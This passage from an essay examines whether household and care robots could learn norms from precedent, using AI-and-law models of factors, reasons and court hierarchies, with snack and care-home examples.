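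One of Bench-Capon's examples is a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The owner, Mason, had taken security measures, but the other side argued that the recipe was easy to duplicate. Mason won, and Bench-Capon reads the decision as ranking security measures above the possibility of reverse engineering. The misappropriation in that case was a breach of confidence, so a model that doesn't divide cases into issues could fail to apply the precedent to a competitor who bribed an employee. With issues, the ranking still applies to secrecy and the bribery settles the separate issue of improper means, so a single precedent can apply to more cases.

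The division also requires design decisions. Bench-Capon's argument works only if security measures count towards both whether the information was valuable and whether the owner kept it secret. He adds the link to value himself because it seems to fit the court's reasoning. Another analyst might have left it out, and the program then could not have countered the claim that easily duplicated information has no value.

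Bench-Capon accepts issues because they appear in statutes and leading cases, but he objects to the layers between issues and base-level facts. According to Canavotto and Horty, he holds that knowledge engineers invented these layers to describe how judges reason, and that judges have never adopted them. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, he argues that the layers are invaluable for explaining a decision but shouldn't constrain later ones.

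This objection is less serious for a household than for a court. Jack and Jo can agree that a child who makes their bed has done something towards tidying the room. Canavotto and Horty concede that precedents about middle-level factors have little force where the authorities don't agree on the hierarchy. They add that the same is true of base-level factors, so the limit applies to the whole method. For example, two nurses who disagree about what matters to a patient can't follow each other's precedents, however carefully a program compares them.

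Bench-Capon also objects that different facts can establish the same factor to different degrees, and this objection applies to households too. If hitting another pupil also counts as misbehaving at school, Jo's decision about an inattentive child requires Jack to give ice cream to a child who has hit somebody, even though most parents would say that Jo never meant that.

Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, answer by letting middle-level factors vary in degree. In their version of the family example, the child who got ice cream had folded his clothes and been inattentive. They give his tidiness a value of 2 and his behaviour at school a value of 3. The second child made her bed, which earns a 3 for tidiness, but interrupted her teacher. The first decision would require ice cream for her only if she were guaranteed at least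 a 2 for tidiness and a 3 for school. She meets the first condition, but the decision doesn't guarantee the second, because the first child never interrupted anyone. Her parents may therefore refuse.

The numbers are only for convenience, and any ordering would work, including a partial one that leaves some things unranked. But somebody still has to say that making a bed is tidier than folding clothes, and the robot will have to ask more often. Describing degrees more precisely therefore requires people to do some of the ranking that precedent was supposed to supply.

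Prakken and van Woerkom also show that much depends on whether people record a middle-level factor. In their simpler model, Jo's finding that one child's folded clothes made the room tidy doesn't imply that another child's made bed did the same. But if Jack finds that the bed made the room tidy, Jo's decision applies to him. A robot's interface should therefore ask parents which findings they want to make, rather than fill them in automatically.

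### Language models that look for factors

A practical reply to the objection is to have a language model describe the cases. Some of this work predates current models. At the 2023 seminar, Ken Satoh presented a system that extracts the legally relevant facts from an ordinary description of a case and passes them to hand-coded rules. Bench-Capon mentions a similar proposal in which machine learning assigns factors to cases and a program then uses those factors to explain the outcomes.

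In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka, Wesley Oliver and Kevin Ashley had GPT-4 label sentences in court opinions by whether they described a legal factor. Law students then confirmed or rejected each label. The researchers compared GPT-4's labels with the students' and with a reference set, and concluded that the model was a useful starting point for large-scale annotation. Their conclusion is about saving human labour, and it doesn't show that a robot could rely on the labels without a person checking them.

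In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), the same four researchers tried to automate the list of factors too. They gave language models raw court opinions and had them propose and define factors, with a little human help. These factors predicted case outcomes moderately well, but less well than factors defined by experts. Newer models would probably do better, but even perfect predictions would only show that the factors fit past decisions, and those decisions may not mention a feature like fever at all.

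A model that agrees closely with human coders on single factors can still misdescribe many cases. If it is right about each factor 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will describe a situation with four possible factors entirely correctly about 81% of the time. With CATO's 26 factors, that falls to about a quarter of the time. Many of these errors won't affect the robot's answer, so its answers will be right more often than its descriptions. However, an error in a recorded precedent is worse than one in a new situation, because the precedent constrains later decisions. Parents should therefore check the description of a case whenever their decision on it becomes a precedent. This takes a few seconds if the robot reads out four factors.

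A court opinion is also easier to describe than a situation in a home, because the judge has already selected the facts that matter and written them down. The robot has to pick them out from what it sees and hears. Studies of opinions therefore probably overestimate how well the same model would find factors in a home.

### Guidance without factors

Some researchers do without a list of factors and let people or models compare cases in plain language. *Case Repositories* (2023), by K. J. Kevin Feng, Quan Ze Chen and colleagues, proposes a way to build a collection of cases for guiding AI systems. The researchers start with questions that people might ask a system in some field. Experts identify what matters in answering them, a language model writes variations that differ in those respects, and members of the public judge what the system should do in each. The experts' list resembles a list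 of factors, but the researchers use it to produce varied cases, not to prove anything from them.

Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang use stored judgements more directly in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). They give earlier decisions to a person or language model that has to apply a vague standard to a new case. They found that, compared with written rules, these precedents brought the judgements of both people and models closer to those of the group whose standard it was. This is evidence that concrete cases can convey a norm better than a general statement of it, even without factors.

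*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, derives principles from judgements. The data are pairs of answers from a language model, each marked with the answer people preferred. A model proposes principles that could explain the choices, and the method groups similar proposals and keeps those that best reproduce the data. The result is a short list of principles in English, which the researchers test by measuring how often a model that follows only these principles makes the same choices as the people did.

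This takes much less work than scoring each case on several duties, as MedEthEx requires. It has the same underdetermination problem, and the principles are harder to check. MedEthEx's clauses provably reproduced all four of its training verdicts, but an English principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" yields no verdict until a model or a person interprets it. Preferences between answers also show what people liked, which isn't always what they think the system ought to have said.

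If a language model compares the cases, the robot can no longer prove that its answer is consistent with earlier decisions, or that those decisions leave a question open. It needs the second proof to determine when to ask. A language model can express uncertainty, but its assessment may be wrong.

However, a proof from factors is unreliable if the list omits a fact that matters. A language model given an ordinary description of the afternoon may detect that the child has a fever even though nobody listed it. A designer could therefore leave the comparison of precedents to a program and use a language model to check for anything unusual that the factors don't cover. If the model finds something, the robot would ask a parent before following the precedent. It would be difficult to decide how unusual something has to be, since parents would soon switch off a robot that asked about irrelevant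 details, such as a plaster on the child's knee when it is deciding about a snack.

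## Where the analogy with common law holds and where it fails

The case for teaching robots by precedent rests largely on an analogy with common law. English and American courts built detailed law on contracts, accidents and much else by deciding one dispute at a time, under a duty to respect earlier decisions. If a robot's overseers worked the same way, the argument goes, they should be able to build detailed norms too. This follows only if the duty to respect precedent explains most of the courts' success. Much of that success may instead come from trained judges, lawyers on both sides, appeals, and a legislature that can correct the courts.

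Legal scholars have recently compared law and AI more broadly. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, write that research on how AI systems should act has generally overlooked law. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) proposes that statutes and case law could "coach" AI systems, because law already contains well-developed answers to similar problems. A robot may well learn a good deal about negligence from case law, but no court has ruled on which snacks a particular child may have, so the family has to set those precedents itself.

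### Who would do the work of a court

| Common-law court | Household robot | Agent with millions of users |
|---|---|---|
| A judge has legal authority over the dispute. | Parents have authority over their own child, but not over every guest. | The company controls the software but has little authority over family life. |
| The judge publishes reasons. | A parent names a reason in a few seconds. | Overseers give more reasons than anyone can read. |
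| Lawyers argue for both sides. | The child may argue, but absent people can't. | Software could argue for both sides. |
| The loser can appeal. | There is usually nobody to appeal to. | The company could set up a review board. |
| The legislature can override the courts. | Parents can announce a general rule. | Lawmakers can pass a law, and the company can update the software. |

It is easy to establish who has authority over snacks, but harder for most other things. Parents have hardly any authority over a grandmother who lives with them. In a care home, a nurse may decide when the robot reminds a resident to take her tablets, but not whether the resident may have an overnight visitor. The designer therefore has to record who may decide which questions.

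Even when a judge gives reasons, courts disagree about how much of the opinion binds later courts. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) explains that most courts treat a statement as binding only if it was necessary for the outcome. Several American state courts and one federal court of appeals also accept any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. Suppose a parent tells the robot, "Dinner isn't soon, so yes. And even if it were, the homework would count for more." The remark about homework was not necessary for the outcome, so most courts would not treat it as binding, but the others might. The designer must therefore choose whether the robot records that ranking.

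In a dispute over a trade secret, each company pays a lawyer to find the facts and precedents in its favour. A child can argue well for a snack, but a resident with dementia may have nobody to speak for her when a nurse decides whether the robot should lock her door at night. A program like HYPO could present arguments for both sides, but only from the factors on its list.

Courts also mostly judge events that have already happened. They can take months, and a higher court can still reverse an order to pay damages. A parent answers the robot within a few seconds, before it acts, using whatever facts the robot reports. An appeal can change the norm, but it can't undo a dose the patient has already swallowed.

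The legislature's role is the easiest to fill. Rachlinski (2006) contrasts courts, which build law from the ground up, with legislatures, which build it from the top down. Parents can do both. If their precedents turn out badly, they can ban snacks after five o'clock, and the designer can rank this ban above every precedent. But if parents add such bans often, they are writing rules again.

### Whose decisions bind whom

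A common-law court's decisions bind only some other courts. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models a simplified version of the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court is at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and about 170 County Courts. Each court's decisions bind the courts below it, and County Court decisions bind no court.

A family could copy this structure by ranking the parents above a babysitter. However, Di Florio and colleagues require that if two courts rank above a third, one must rank above the other. Two equal parents break this condition. The designer could treat them as a single court whose judges take turns, or use the same researchers' later model in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, which drops the condition.

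For an agent with millions of users, each home could resemble a County Court, with decisions that apply only in that home. Families could then disagree without creating conflicting precedents, but each would start without any. The company could offer other families' decisions as suggestions, much as a court may consider a foreign judgment without having to follow it.

If the company pooled everyone's decisions instead, it would have to choose between communities that disagree. Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how following the majority leaves out minority views. When the AI company Anthropic asked members of the public to vote on principles for a language model, the resulting list contained the principles that most voters supported. Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles that give less weight to majority opinion where basic rights are at stake, as constitutional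 law does. For example, communities may differ on whether a care robot should tell adult children that their mother has been drinking, and a majority of strangers has no obvious right to decide that for her.

### Two decisions that contradict each other

People who decide separately will sometimes contradict each other. Ilaria Canavotto's *Inconsistent Precedents and Deontic Logic* (in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Two teachers give a student, Ann, more time for an assignment because she will be at a conference all week. They then refuse Bob, who will be at a conference for two days, and he complains that Ann was in a similar situation. The teachers might reply that his conference is shorter, but there is not always such a difference to point to. Canavotto adds that training data, which some researchers want to treat as precedents,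 is typically inconsistent.

Suppose that two separated parents each have a robot childminder. Each has made one decision about snacks, and they now merge the records:

    mother:  {homework, friend, dinner}     reason: {homework}   allow
    father:  {homework, dinner, dessert}    reason: {dinner}     refuse

The mother's decision ranks {homework} above {dinner}, and the father's ranks them the opposite way, so the case base is already inconsistent. Adding a decision can't remove either ranking, so every possible decision fails the reason model's consistency test. The robot may therefore neither allow nor refuse a snack, even when the only factors are a visiting friend and an earlier dessert, which neither parent has compared.

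Canavotto develops a repair that John Horty suggested, under which a decision may leave old inconsistencies in place but may not add new ones. A new inconsistency is a pair of reasons that the case base ranks in both directions only after the decision.

When all four factors are present, a parent can't allow the snack because of the homework alone. That would rank {homework} above {dinner, dessert}, and the father's decision implies the opposite. A parent also can't refuse because of dinner alone, since the mother's decision ranks {homework, friend} above {dinner}. Either ruling would introduce a new contradiction, because the mother never considered dessert and the father never considered a visiting friend. But a parent may allow the snack because of the homework and the friend together, or refuse it because of dinner and dessert together, since the earlier decisions don't rank these pairs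 against each other.

Canavotto shows that this test always permits at least one decision and never produces contradictory duties. She also reduces it to a simpler one. The robot must give a particular answer if at least one precedent settles the situation that way and none settles it the other way. In all other situations, either answer is acceptable, given a suitable reason. For the merged records, the results are:

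| | Dinner soon | Dessert eaten | Dinner soon and dessert eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework done | Precedents clash | Open | Refuse (father's decision) |
| Friend visiting | Open | Open | Open |
| Homework done and friend visiting | Allow (mother's decision) | Open | Open |

The contradiction now affects one situation instead of all nine, but that situation is probably common, and no further decision can settle it. If the parents agree next week that the homework should prevail, the robot will have two precedents for giving the snack, but the father's old decision will still support refusing. The robot would have to ask every time, because the repaired test has no way to discard a precedent.

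### Ranking precedents by court and date

Common-law systems have ways to retire precedents. Di Florio and colleagues first discard decisions by courts that have no authority over the present one, decisions that a court with the necessary power has overruled, and decisions made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. If the remaining precedents conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

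An example from Di Florio and colleagues shows why counting precedents isn't enough. The High Court must decide a dispute with three relevant precedents, two favouring the plaintiff and one favouring the defendant. The Supreme Court has overruled one of the plaintiff's two precedents. The Court of Appeal then decided the other contrary to the Supreme Court's new ruling, which it had no power to do. By their definitions, only the third precedent is binding, so the defendant should win. A program that followed the majority of similar cases would have decided for the plaintiff.

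Neither of the separated parents ranks above the other, so only the date could settle a conflict between their decisions. The later decision would prevail, which would reward whichever parent spoke last. The parents could instead treat a joint decision as coming from a higher court than either parent alone. Similarly, the UK Supreme Court sits in a larger panel than usual when it overrules one of its own decisions.

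The ranking of courts is itself knowledge that somebody must encode, and experts can encode it differently. In 2024, Di Florio and colleagues treated the Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions, with exceptions, but in the later paper they treated it as not bound. For a family, the equivalent question is whether a parent needs a special reason to change their mind.

### Mistakes and the order of cases

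A bad decision constrains later ones just as much as a good one, and the order in which questions come up can matter a great deal. Suppose a mother and father have agreed to respect each other's decisions. The mother thinks finished homework outweighs dinner, while the father thinks dinner outweighs homework and a visiting friend together.

- If the first request comes to the mother when the homework is done and dinner is soon, she allows the snack because of the homework. The father must then allow one the next day, when a friend is visiting as well.
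- If the first request comes to the father on the day of the friend's visit, he refuses because of dinner. The mother must then refuse the next day, when there is no friend.

The parents' opinions are the same in both versions, and both parents follow the precedents correctly, yet whether the child gets snacks before dinner depends on who was at home the first time. Courts have this problem too, but several judges may consider a disputed point before the highest court settles it, whereas in a family the first answer takes effect immediately.

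In *Bad Beginnings*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander dismisses the idea of a special kind of legal reasoning by analogy with precedent as a fantasy. He adds that such reasoning would be deformed by its bad beginnings if it did exist. If judges decided an early case wrongly, an analogy with it extends their mistake to a new one.

Overruling lets people correct mistakes, but it makes the norms less predictable, and predictability is one of the main reasons for having precedents. American lawyers disagree sharply about this trade-off. When the US Supreme Court overruled its earlier abortion decisions in 2022, the majority called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". As Caputo notes, the dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle. A family can overrule its decisions about snacks more freely than a care home can overrule its own, because dozens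 of staff and residents may have come to rely on what the care home's robot does.

A designer also has to make sure that overruling a decision removes all its effects. Canavotto shows that if a precedent already supports a new decision, adding that decision to the case base changes no rankings. But recording it causes a problem if someone later overrules the original. If the robot had stored every snack it gave under Monday's decision as a separate precedent, forty copies would still require the same answer after the parents overruled that decision. The robot should store only decisions that people made when no earlier precedent dictated the answer.

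### Whether a single case is a good basis for a norm

In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer (2006) questions the traditional common-law view that a concrete dispute helps judges make rules by showing them the real people and facts a rule will affect. Whoever makes a rule needs to know what the many people and situations it covers are like, but a judge who has to decide one dispute may think that dispute and its most striking features are more typical than they are. Oliver Wendell Holmes warned in 1904 that great cases make bad law, but he thought such cases were exceptional, whereas Schauer suggests that the problem may affect the common-law method in general.

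The same thing could easily happen with a robot. Suppose a grandmother has told her robot to stay out of her bedroom at night. One night it hears a thud and stays outside, and in the morning her daughter finds her on the floor with a broken hip. Thinking of the fall, the daughter decides that a loud noise outweighs the request for privacy. The robot will now enter the bedroom after every thud, even though most thuds at night are probably dropped books.

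Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's warning very persuasive but suggests his overall verdict on common law may be too severe. One reason to think so is that later decision-makers can distinguish a precedent. If the robot hears the grandmother chatting on the telephone after a thud, that adds a new factor in favour of staying outside. The daughter's decision doesn't settle that situation, so the robot can ask again.

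This protection is weaker for a robot than for a court. Someone who stands to lose under an old precedent can hire a lawyer to look for a difference between the cases. The robot applies the precedent automatically whenever the listed factors match, so nobody has a reason to look for a difference, even though a dropped book and a fall may produce the same factors.

In another respect, a robot's overseers have an advantage over a judge, because the robot can record cases that never lead to a dispute. If it had told the daughter that it heard thirty thuds last year and only one was a fall, she might have asked it to knock first. Such records directly address Schauer's worry that people mistake one memorable case for a typical one, though they would not correct every distortion.

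### Rules, or decisions on their facts

The value of distinguishing also depends on what a precedent is. Alexander argued in *Constrained by Precedent* (1989) that a precedent constrains later courts only if it lays down a rule that they must follow. If they could add an exception whenever they found a new fact, they could escape almost any precedent. On this view, a court that distinguishes a precedent overrules part of it. Grant Lamond argued in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) that precedents do not create rules. In his view, a court decides what the balance of reasons supports on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct on those facts. According to Canavotto, the reason model builds on Lamond's theory.

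Robots built on the two views can behave quite differently. On Alexander's view, the parent's decision on Monday could lay down a rule that a child who has finished their homework gets a snack. This rule would settle all six situations in which the homework is done and something counts against a snack, whereas under the reason model the decision settles only two. Alexander's robot is more predictable and interrupts people less often. But it is more exposed to Schauer's objection, because it would give a snack to a child who has already had dessert, a situation the parent never considered.

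Di Florio and colleagues mention a model that combines the two. Higher courts constrain lower courts more tightly than courts constrain themselves, so a lower court must follow a higher court's precedent whenever the precedent's reason applies. A family could similarly let the parents distinguish each other's decisions but require a babysitter to follow them strictly. That seems sensible if the parents are hard to reach, though the babysitter would still need permission to depart from a precedent in an emergency.

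### When authority is not enough

A system of precedent sometimes requires judges to follow decisions they think are wrong. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who considered this the whole point of such a system. There is a good case for it in law, because people need to know their legal position, and a settled answer is often more useful than a slightly better one.

In ethics, a settled answer can be wrong. Suppose a hospital committee decides that a robot may tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work, because the truth distresses her. Even if staff and robots followed this precedent consistently for years, that would not be evidence that lying to her was right.

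Precedent still has some moral weight, as Bob's complaint shows. If Ann deserved more time, fairness requires the teachers to give a similar student more time too. Even if they were too generous to Ann, Bob can reasonably ask for the same generosity. But if a robot wrongly restrained one patient, fairness would not require it to restrain the next.

The analogy with common law is strongest where the right answer depends mostly on what somebody with authority has decided. Parents can make it acceptable for their child to have a snack before dinner by allowing it, but a committee can't make it right to deceive a patient by approving it. Many of a care robot's decisions lie between these cases. For example, whether it should wake a resident to give her medicine depends partly on the home's policy and partly on what is good for her.

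Precedent doesn't remove the need for moral judgement either, because earlier decisions can leave questions open. Comparing cases also requires judgement. Caputo cites Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways, so people need principles to tell which similarities matter. In the reason model, the list of factors determines which similarities count, and a case base can be consistent even if it ignores a patient's dignity.

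A designer could protect against the worst mistakes by placing a few prohibitions above all precedents, as Olson and Forbus did with their moral axioms. A ban on restraining patients without a doctor's approval would hold even if the night staff had decided otherwise a hundred times. For less serious matters, the people affected should be able to challenge a precedent because it is wrong, even if they can't point to any new factor. A robot's overseers need a procedure for giving up such a precedent, as Rawls expected of his judges.
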